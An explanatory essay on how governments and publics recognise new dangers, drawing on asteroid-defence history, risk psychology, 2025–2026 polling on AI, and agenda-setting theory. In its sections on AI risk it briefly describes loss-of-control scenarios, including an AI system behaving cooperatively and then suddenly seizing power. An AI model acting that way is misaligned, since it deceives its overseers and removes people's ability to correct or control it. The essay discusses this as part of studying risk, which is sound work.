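# How governments come to recognise AI risks, and what leads states to agree on threats from new technologies

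## What it means for a government to recognise a threat

Political actors recognise a threat when they accept that a danger is real and calls for action. They show this through the statements they make, the money they spend, the laws they pass and the agreements they reach with other states. Psychologists, political scientists and students of international relations have examined parts of this process for decades, mostly in connection with nuclear weapons, pollution, disease and climate change, and more recently artificial intelligence. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes two public expressions of concern about AI from 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later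 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Whether a government recognised a danger is a separate question from how large the danger was, because a government can overlook a large danger or recognise one that turns out to be small. Showing who believed what, and when, therefore requires its own evidence.

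A hazard is a source of possible harm. A laboratory's stock of a lethal virus is a hazard even behind locked doors. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so better locks lower the risk without changing the hazard. "Threat" is a more political word. A leader who calls a rival state, a group or a condition a threat has judged that it is likely to do serious harm, and that judgement can greatly overstate or understate the risk.

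A similar distinction applies to public opinion, between concern, which people express when a pollster asks whether something worries them, and salience, which is how much the issue matters to them relative to everything else they care about. The NASA Office of Inspector General's audit *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which six in ten Americans called monitoring dangerous asteroids a top priority for NASA. The survey shows broad concern, but it does not measure how much asteroids matter to the same people compared with prices or health care when they vote. The audit also found that one full-time civil servant was overseeing the office responsible for planetary defense.

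### Five stages, and what counts as evidence for each

Recognition is easier to study in stages that leave a public record.

| Stage | What counts as evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness among specialists | Published papers, workshops, estimates of likelihood | Whether anyone outside the field has noticed |
| A place on the political agenda | Hearings, parliamentary questions, official requests for a study | Whether the government agrees with the warning |
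| Official acceptance | A government statement or strategy that treats the danger as real and gives someone the job of dealing with it | Whether it will pay for the work |
| Money or law | Budgets, staff, statutes with duties and deadlines | Whether the work gets done |
| International commitment | Agreed texts, duties to notify or consult, joint bodies | Whether states keep to it |

A danger need not pass through these stages in order. A legislature may pass a law before the responsible agency has accepted the problem, and scientists in several countries may build a joint network before any of their governments has a policy. A danger can also stall at one stage for years, or fall back. This often happens quietly, when a budget lapses, a post stays empty or a summit drops the subject. For example, according to Brookings, international AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but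 policymakers at the next one, in Paris in 2025, moved away from the most extreme risks.

International commitments differ in legal weight. A declaration states a view that governments share. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI, for example, created no legal duties. A political commitment promises particular conduct, such as sharing data or warning others of an accident, but a government that breaks it damages only its reputation. A treaty binds a state in international law once the state has consented to it, usually by ratifying it at home. If a state breaches the treaty, the other parties have a legal complaint, though often no court to take it to. A standing institution is a body with members, a mandate and often a secretariat, which continues working after the ministers' meeting ends. States may create one by treaty or through a much less formal agreement, so the legal weight of an agreement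 is a poor guide to how much activity it produces.

### Which AI danger?

The term "AI risk" covers at least three kinds of danger, so a government that says it takes AI risk seriously has not yet said which dangers it recognises. Misuse means that people use an AI system to do harm, for instance to design a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Wider social and strategic harm includes unemployment, the concentration of wealth and power, the erosion of trust in what people see and read, and military competition between states, all of which can occur without misuse or loss of control. These categories can overlap, as when someone misuses AI to run a campaign of mass manipulation that also causes wider social harm.

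It can be consistent to accept one of these dangers and reject another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion mainly by how far and how fast experts expect AI to advance, and whether they think its makers can keep it under control. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every field, within a few years, and expect its operators to control it. They fear that a rival will get there first and be able to neutralise everyone else's defences easily. Adherents of the extinction doctrine share the forecast but not the confidence in control, and expect humanity to die out or permanently lose its say over the future. Adherents of the replacement doctrine reject the forecast. They expect AI to take over some or most human work, with large economic gains and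 real social damage, but not to overturn the economy or the balance of military power.

The paper concedes that the schools overlap and that many experts hedge between them. Still, the division explains why a government of the dominance school can agree that AI is extremely dangerous and respond by building it faster, which would otherwise look like confusion.

Beliefs about the technology are probably not the whole explanation. Misuse has a culprit, and governments already have police, criminal law and export controls to use against culprits. They have no comparable institutions for loss of control, and accepting that risk means accepting that a country's own leading companies may be the source of the danger. Timing also matters. According to Brookings, policymakers tend to dismiss existential risk as overblown and speculative. The Brookings commentary largely supported putting other AI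 harms first, because they were more urgent and resources are scarce, but insisted that states must eventually face the larger problem. This relied on the claim, made in July 2025, that AI firms were not very close to building anything that could threaten humanity. AI capabilities have advanced considerably since then, so anyone who still favours that order of priorities has to justify it again.

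### Is AI a slow-moving threat?

A slow-moving threat is one whose causes build up over years and whose harm lies mostly in the future. Climate change is the standard example. Whether AI is another depends partly on the danger in question, since unemployment could spread over decades while a cyberattack takes minutes. Amadori and colleagues report both fast and slow pathways to loss of control. A single system could behave cooperatively and then suddenly seize power, or people could hand over economic, political and social functions bit by bit until little remains for them to decide.

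The argument that general intelligence will arrive abruptly rests on exponential growth, which a Brookings commentary illustrates with an empty Lake Michigan. Someone adds a few ounces of water to the lakebed and doubles the amount every 18 months. After 60 years almost no water is visible. After 80 years the water is 40 feet deep, and five years later the lake is full. The commentary rejects the comparison because exponential growth in a finite system must eventually stop and nobody can guarantee that AI progress will stay exponential. It agrees with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who said in 2024 that the arrival of general intelligence "is not going to be an event" and would take years, maybe decades.

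The objection correctly shows that the growth must end, but not whether it will end before or after reaching the dangerous level. If the lake is even roughly the right picture, AI moves slowly while governments have time to prepare and quickly once the evidence is plain to everybody. Policies designed for either slow-moving or fast-moving dangers would then be an awkward fit for AI.

### Asteroid impact, stage by stage

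Asteroid impact is a good worked example because the record is long and covers all five stages. Almost nobody has a commercial or strategic interest in asteroids, so lobbying and competition between states do little to explain the delays. The threat is not slow-moving in the sense used here, since a strike is about as likely in this century as in the last.

Specialists understood the essentials of the asteroid threat early. In 1941 Fletcher Watson estimated how often asteroids hit the Earth, using the first three that astronomers had found on orbits approaching it. Few other scientists gave the threat much thought until 1980, when Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an impact, and the dust it spread around the globe, had ended the age of the dinosaurs. The following year, NASA held a workshop on the physical and human consequences of a collision.

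The risk of asteroid impacts reached the political agenda after an asteroid passed close to the Earth in 1989. An American engineering society took up the matter, and in 1990 the science committee of the House of Representatives directed NASA to study how to find such objects. According to an archived page from NASA's Ames Research Center, the committee reasoned that a strike was extremely unlikely but would have extremely large consequences, so it was "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat". The study was published as Morrison (1992), but few people backed its proposal for a systematic search, the Spaceguard Survey. In testimony a decade later, *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, Morrison (2002) recalled very little recognition or support for the issue outside that committee.

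Progress then stalled. In 1994 the fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left scars in its atmosphere larger than the Earth, and in the same week the House asked NASA for a ten-year survey. An expert committee drew up the plan. According to Morrison (2000) in *NEO News*, NASA effectively rejected the committee's recommendations in the letter it sent with them to Congress in 1995. Official acceptance came on 21 May 1998, after a false alarm about one asteroid and a run of television documentaries, when the NASA official Carl Pilcher told a House subcommittee that the agency was committed to finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects larger than 1 kilometre within ten years. NASA also undertook to raise the search budget to about $3.5 million a year. Two years later, the astronomers involved were still arguing by e-mail about when the ten years had begun.

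Asteroids about a kilometre or more across are large enough to do global damage if they hit Earth, and astronomers have found most of those near Earth. Astronomy (2025) puts the number known in 1998 at about 200, or some 20 per cent of the total. The share had reached perhaps 85 per cent by the time the National Research Council published *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 found and an estimated 50 still to find, which means about 95 per cent have been found.

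A much smaller share has been found of the smaller objects, which could devastate a city or a region, although the legal mandate to find them was stronger. A 2005 statute set NASA the goal of finding 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres across by 2020. The administration did not budget for it, Congress approved no new money, and the National Research Council found little progress five years on. NASA missed the deadline. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the share found rose from 24 per cent in 2014 to about 45 per cent in April 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reported that NASA's planetary defence officer put it at about 40 per cent in February 2026, and ESA's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025) gives about 30 per cent for a somewhat smaller class, between 100 and 300 metres. All these shares rest on estimates of how many objects exist. The search has lacked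 sensitive enough telescopes, as Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society explains in ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026). NASA is building a space telescope that is sensitive enough, but a shortage of funds delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028. A law that sets a deadline without providing a budget is therefore weaker evidence that a government has recognised a threat than it looks.

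The international stage is the one that a dramatic event seems to explain fully. On 15 February 2013 a meteor 18 metres across exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs and injured more than 1,000 people. That same month, a United Nations working group recommended two new bodies (Johnson and Drolshagen, 2015, *IAWN/SMPAG Report*). The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings space agencies together to study how to deflect an object. The UN committee on outer space endorsed both bodies in June, and the General Assembly did so in December.

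But the plan predated the Chelyabinsk meteor. The Spaceguard Centre's *United Nations Takes Aim at Asteroid Threat to Earth* dates the UN team that drafted it to 2001, and the B612 Foundation's *Astronauts and cosmonauts call for global cooperation on asteroid threat* reports that an association of astronauts proposed a warning network and a mission planning group to the UN in 2008. Chelyabinsk may have made the last steps easier, but the dates alone cannot establish that. Its only clearly documented effect is on the size threshold for preparing for an impact. IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* (2017) advises governments to begin preparations on the ground when an object larger than 20 metres has more than a 10 per cent chance of striking within 20 years. The two bodies chose 20 metres because an object that small had done surprising damage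 in Russia. The American survey goals, set at a kilometre and then at 140 metres, did not cover objects of that size.

Both bodies are standing institutions, but neither is based on a treaty. Participants in the warning network sign a "Statement of Intent", and by early 2017 eight had signed, including an amateur observer in Britain. The network's main rule is to issue a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of impact. IAWN and SMPAG defend this threshold as a compromise between alarming people too readily and telling them too late. In January 2025 the chance that an asteroid named 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 rose above 1 per cent. NASA, which coordinates the network, notified the UN, and by the end of February further observations had cut the chance of impact to almost zero.

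## How the public judges distant and unfamiliar dangers

People learn about most large dangers second-hand. Nobody alive has seen an asteroid destroy a city or an AI system permanently escape human control, so people base their opinions of these dangers on descriptions, feelings and partly relevant memories. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people form such opinions, mostly with American volunteers and mostly on hazards such as nuclear power and, later, climate change. Their work helps to explain why most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but far fewer count it among the issues that decide their vote.

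### From a description to a worry

People often react to a newly described danger first with a feeling, and some kinds of danger provoke much stronger feelings than others. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how voluntary the exposure is, how many people one accident could kill and how well scientists understand the harm. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could use factor analysis, a statistical method, to find two underlying dimensions that explained most of the variation. One is dread, which is high when people feel they cannot control a hazard, when it could kill many at once, and when those who bear the risk are not those who benefit. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, invisible, poorly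 understood and slow to show its effects.

Dread mattered more for politics. The more of it a hazard provoked, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it, whereas experts' ratings of risk tended to follow the number of deaths per year. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it 20th. Ignorance is a tempting explanation but probably the wrong one, because lay people in these studies knew that nuclear power killed few people in an ordinary year. They were reacting to how bad an extraordinary year could be, which annual deaths leave out. (The two dimensions predict how the average person will rank hazards much better than they predict what any one individual will think.)

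Loss of control over AI would presumably score high on both dimensions, while a chatbot that helps with homework would not. A person who answers a question about "AI" may have either in mind.

People also judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. This works when the examples people remember are representative, but not when newspapers have selected them. Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978) that volunteers thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, although disease killed more than ten times as many.

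Web searches about AI follow a similar pattern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager, and the lawsuit that followed over a chatbot. Searches measure curiosity rather than judgements of likelihood, but their timing fits the pattern. Human extinction has never happened, so people take their examples from elsewhere. A Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* could picture self-driving trucks running up and down his own motorway day and night, but his example of the larger danger was the film *Terminator*.

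People can make opposite choices about the same risk depending on whether they read the odds or learn them from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues (2004) offered students either a sure payoff of 3 or an 80 per cent chance of 4. Of those who read the odds, 36 per cent gambled, compared with 88 per cent of those who had to learn the odds by drawing as many samples from each option as they liked. Readers gave too much weight to the less likely outcome, winning nothing, and samplers gave it too little, partly because many stopped sampling before they had seen it often enough.

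If a disaster has probability *p* each year, the chance of living *n* years without seeing one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a once-in-a-century flood and 40 years of adult life, this is 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent. About two-thirds of people would therefore never see the flood in those 40 years, which they could take as first-hand evidence that it does not happen.

Elke Weber used this result in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) to explain why global warming alarmed so few people. They knew of it from graphs and reports, but their own experience of the weather gave them little reason to fear it. Weber argued that when the two conflict, people usually follow their experience, because it carries emotion and emotion gets them to act. This problem may be worse for AI than for the climate. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has hundreds of harmless encounters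 with it, and each may add to a feeling of safety, although they provide little information about how a much more capable system would behave. The experiments also suggest why polls find so much worry about AI catastrophe. A pollster's question is a description, and people tend to overweight rare outcomes that have just been described to them.

Public concern rises surprisingly little with the number of victims. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let volunteers give part of their fee to a hunger charity. Those who read about one girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

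This insensitivity extends even to human extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Fewer than a quarter thought that going from 80 per cent to everybody was worse than going from nobody to 80 per cent. But when the researchers asked people to assume that survivors would go on to build a very good and lasting civilisation, about three-quarters did. So people seem to have given the first answer more because they were not thinking about the future than because they had decided it does not matter.

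### Does one worry crowd out another?

Weber warned that frightening people about the climate could make them worry less about other things, because they may have a finite pool of worry. This hypothesis goes back to work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. Weber's evidence included a study of farmers in the Argentine Pampas. When a forecast made them more worried about the climate, they worried less about politics, although nothing in politics had changed.

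The COVID-19 pandemic was a much bigger test, and the hypothesis did badly. Darrick Evensen, Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020 and found that concern about the virus had not displaced concern about climate change. Matthew Sisco, Sara Constantino and colleagues, including Weber (2023), tested worry and attention separately and found that the pandemic drew attention away from climate change but did not reduce worry about it.

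If this is right, attention is the scarce resource. A person can fear a dozen things, and surveys that ask about fears one at a time will record them all, but a legislature's timetable and a front page have room for far fewer. In April 2026 Chapman University in California ran a survey of this kind with 1,221 American adults. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, an article on a Greek news site, 61 per cent were afraid or very afraid of corrupt officials, 58 per cent of a world war and 52 per cent of AI harming the political process.

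### What people tell pollsters about AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of random samples of Americans and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in each. In the Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer. Pollsters who offer no middle answer find more optimists. In one such poll, by Quinnipiac University in March, 34 per cent said AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives and 55 per cent expected more harm.

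Most also think the technology is moving too quickly. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly, with a sampling error of 2.9 points either way. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats said it was developing too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. In a YouGov poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov 2026, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*).

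In late September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser reasonably takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, but "could potentially" covers even a small one. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can honestly answer "somewhat concerned", and so can someone who puts it at one in two. When Quinnipiac asked the same people to choose, more were concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52 per cent) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33 per cent).

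Pollsters elsewhere asked related questions in autumn 2026. etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026) covers a German survey by the digital industry association Bitkom. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) covers a Russian survey by a science magazine and a polling group. Nova's *76% от българите очакват изкуственият интелект да промени живота и работата им* (2026) covers a Bulgarian survey for an AI trade fair.

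| Country | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Germany (etailment) | Published in November, 1,006 people aged 16 and over | Whether they fear that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity | 49% do |
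| Russia (Komsomolskaya Pravda) | 3–6 November, 1,800 adults online | Whether fears of AI getting out of human control are justified or exaggerated | 59% justified, 31% exaggerated |
| Bulgaria (Nova) | 12–18 October, 1,002 adults face to face | Their biggest worries about AI | 44% loss of jobs, 15% loss of human control over important decisions |

The questions differ too much for these figures to be used to rank the four countries. The Bulgarian result is low at least partly because people were naming their main worries, and they thought of jobs before control. In the German sample, 56 per cent also saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, so many people evidently hold both views. A fairer comparison needs the same question in every country. Pew asked its "concerned or excited" question in 25 countries in early 2025 and published the results in *How People Around the World View AI*.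 A median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, ranging from 50 per cent in the United States and Italy to 16 per cent in South Korea.

Trends in public concern about AI are harder to establish than headlines suggest. In Pew's surveys of Americans, the ratio of people concerned about AI to people excited about it rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026, a large shift even allowing for a change in the wording. But the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly moved between Quinnipiac's polls of March and September 2026, despite a summer of well-publicised incidents with AI agents. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes AI as climbing into the top ten fears in Chapman's survey for the first time. But according to Gazzetta, Chapman first asked specifically about AI in 2026, so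 the fear may have been just as common before.

### What happens when the question mentions China

Americans want AI slowed down but also want to beat China, and which wish dominates depends on how the pollster frames the question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and about 8 in 10 chose careful development. When AP-NORC asked about each aim separately, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same of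 competing with China.

The most natural reading is that people readily support the race when the question mentions no downside, but most stop supporting it when it would mean less safety. However, none of these pollsters gave a random half of the sample a version that left out China, which would be needed to show that the word itself changes minds.

Small differences in the answer options matter here too, and many more people accept a conditional halt to AI development than a complete one. CBS found very few people who wanted AI stopped completely. A week later, 30 per cent told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

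### Worried, but voting on prices

AI ranks much lower when polls ask about it alongside other issues. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults on 8–12 October 2026 which issues were among the most important for their vote in the midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85 per cent named the economy, 69 per cent health care, 64 per cent the war in Iran and 35 per cent AI. The AI figure somewhat overstates its priority, because people could name as many issues as they liked. About 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, and about 8 in 10 wanted the same for lower living costs, according to the National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*.

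Still, a third of the electorate is a sizeable group. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, in which the use of AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The two surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show that concern about AI has grown, but anyone who still cites the older result as proof that voters do not care should consider the newer one.

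The national debt is a helpful comparison because it is large and well documented but hard to feel. The United States ran a $2 trillion deficit in fiscal 2026, yet only 13 per cent of registered voters in an October poll put debt and spending among their top three issues, compared with 46 per cent for inflation. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland (2026), in *Poll: Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns*, that everybody feels price rises, but debt is more abstract and people "don't think about" such issues "in their daily lives".

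The salience of a danger can also rise and vanish, which general concern rarely does. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that 46 per cent named terrorism the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and fewer than 1 per cent did in August 2026.

### Experiments on what to tell people

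Critics of extinction warnings have long argued that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does. Their argument assumes that people have a finite pool of worry, so more concern about one danger leaves less for others. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their analysis plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harms, or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater worry in every group.

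A sample that size should have revealed a substantial distraction effect. But the experiments measured only what people felt soon after reading a few headlines, so they do not settle the whole dispute. Worrying about one danger apparently does not make people worry less about another, but the critics are also concerned about newspaper space, research money and legislators' time, which are limited.

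Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would get people to act. They work partly for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. On 20–21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. This method makes people choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important. A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often.

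Jobs scored highest and children also did well, while existential risk came last overall. Existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as the weakest theme across all demographics. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero. Each theme had only three messages, so a better-written warning about extinction might likewise have raised the score for existential risk, though probably not above that for jobs.

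The larger weakness is that the scores are relative. They rank messages against one another but don't measure how many people would sign a petition or telephone a representative, and nobody in the study had to do either. The paper's focus groups give some reason to doubt that high-scoring messages would lead people to act. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The danger may also feel less personal than general polls suggest. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of American workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, while 71 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Trippenbach and colleagues were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work for good.

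Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure of extinction messages partly by terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people grow defensive and cling harder to their existing beliefs. That theory is shaky support, because Many Labs 4, a multi-laboratory replication project, tried to reproduce one of its classic results and found no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, and that people engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives. This last point fits better with Weber's work and the truck driver's answer.

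The two experiments' results are compatible, because a headline about extinction can make people more concerned about extinction and still be a poor way to get them to attend a public meeting.

### Does public concern change policy?

Campaigners usually assume that public concern leads governments to act, and there is some basis for this. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research crediting campaigns on civil rights, the climate and gun rights with putting their issues on the political agenda. They plan to mobilise people over jobs and children, and so create demand for laws that also reduce the catastrophic risks. They need to argue more fully that such laws would reduce those risks. For example, a law that keeps chatbots from befriending twelve-year-olds may be good, but it does nothing to stop a company from training a system it cannot control.

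There is a fairly strong case against expecting public opinion to have much influence on policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with what Americans at different incomes wanted in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Once they accounted for the wishes of the affluent and of organised interest groups, the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent effect. Other political scientists reply that average and affluent Americans agree on most questions, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway. That is less reassuring when a wealthy industry opposes them. Even near-unanimous public support doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate.

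Several features of AI currently weaken the link between public opinion and policy. A Quinnipiac University poll found 86 per cent support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, but a politician who ignores that majority risks little while its members vote on prices. Voters also have no obvious party to reward. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that officials and organised interests largely decide the outcome when most voters are not paying attention.

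Governments do not always need public demand to act on a danger. In 1990, a US House committee asked NASA to study asteroids, although hardly anyone else supported the idea.

Data centres may be the exception for AI, because people can see them from the road instead of only reading about them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72 per cent opposed building one in their own community. EconoTimes also cites an October Gallup survey of registered voters in which 30 per cent called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote. That is about the same as the 29 per cent for climate change, which UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* lists last of 11 issues. This opposition can stop a data centre from being built, since local officials often decide on permits and have to answer to residents. But the company can build somewhere else, and the opposition puts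 much less pressure on anyone to make the AI systems inside safer.

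## How problems and accidents reach a government's agenda

Public worry alone rarely puts a problem on a government's agenda, the short list of matters that officials are seriously working on at a given time. Since the 1970s, political scientists have developed four widely used explanations of how problems get there, based mostly on American cases. They differ on how much accidents contribute, which matters for AI because many people who work on its risks expect governments to act only after something has gone badly wrong.

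### Problems, solutions and politics

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines why the US federal government takes up some problems and ignores others that are just as serious. It draws on 247 interviews, carried out over four years, with people who worked on federal health and transport policy. Kingdon concluded that three largely separate processes, which he called streams, run at the same time. In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong through statistics, complaints and crises. In the policy stream, specialists draft and discard proposals, often with no particular crisis in mind. In the political stream, elections, lobbying and the national mood change what politicians are willing to support.

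Major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics briefly coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window. Some windows open on schedule, such as after an election, and others open after an accident. Much then depends on policy entrepreneurs, who invest their time, money or reputation in a proposal and present it as a solution to whatever problem is in the news. Kingdon watched advocates of urban public transport present it first as a remedy for congestion, then for air pollution, and then for the energy shortage.

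If Kingdon was right, a crisis will achieve little when nobody has a workable proposal, and the law that follows a crisis will usually be based on a proposal made before it. His theory is much less useful for predicting when a policy window will open. In *A River Runs Through It*, Michael Jones and colleagues (2016) reviewed 311 studies that had applied the theory. Most were case studies, and many used only parts of it. A researcher who starts from a law that passed can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood that preceded it, so studies done this way illustrate the theory but are weak tests of it.

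The idea that the public influences the agenda is easier to test with numbers. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million tweets about AI by members of the public between 2017 and 2019 with 1,477 by members of Congress. He used vector autoregression, which checks whether the past values of one series improve forecasts of another. In its simplest form the equation for Congress is

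*C*(*t*) = *a* + *b* · *C*(*t* − 1) + *c* · *P*(*t* − 1) + error,

where *C* is congressional attention and *P* is public attention. If *c* is reliably above zero, public attention helps to predict what Congress will talk about next, beyond what Congress's own recent behaviour predicts.

Public attention to AI led congressional attention when people discussed AI in general or its economic effects, but not when they discussed its social and ethical risks. Schiff is cautious about calling any of this causal, and 1,477 tweets in three years is little more than one a day for the whole of Congress. He also cites a study of 100 policy topics by Pablo Barberá and colleagues (2019), which found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities, so AI may have been an exception.

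### Why policy changes in bursts

Policy on most subjects hardly changes for decades and then changes a great deal in a few years. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology, and in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) they explained it by the limits of attention. A legislature can deal with only a few subjects at once and leaves the rest to small groups of committees, agencies and firms. Such a group keeps control, or a "policy monopoly", as long as outsiders accept its view of the subject. Once that view changes, opponents take the matter to courts, states or rival committees, and each new venue attracts more attention.

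In the 1950s a single congressional committee and a single agency promoted American nuclear power as cheap, modern energy. News coverage turned critical from the late 1960s, other committees became involved, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The industry's decline began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people usually blame for it.

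If officials adjusted spending in proportion to many small, independent pieces of news, yearly percentage changes in budgets would roughly form a bell curve. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) instead reports more tiny changes, and far more very large ones, than a bell curve would predict in several Western democracies. Kurtosis measures this pattern as the average of ((*x* − *μ*)/*σ*)^4, where *x* is a yearly percentage change, *μ* the mean and *σ* the standard deviation. It equals 3 for a bell curve and is higher when extreme values are more common.

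The pattern is well established, but its cause is less certain. Pooling steady programmes with volatile ones also produces high kurtosis, even if nobody's attention shifts. The pattern also can't be used to predict which year a burst will come, or whether it will make the rules stricter or looser.

### Attention that fades, and disasters that revive it

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage cycle in which he expected public attention to most problems to fade before the problems ended. At first only specialists know about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident of a quick solution. People gradually realise that a solution would require them to spend money or give up convenience. Their interest declines, and the subject settles at a low level of attention with occasional revivals. Americans' fear of terrorism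 after 2001 followed this course.

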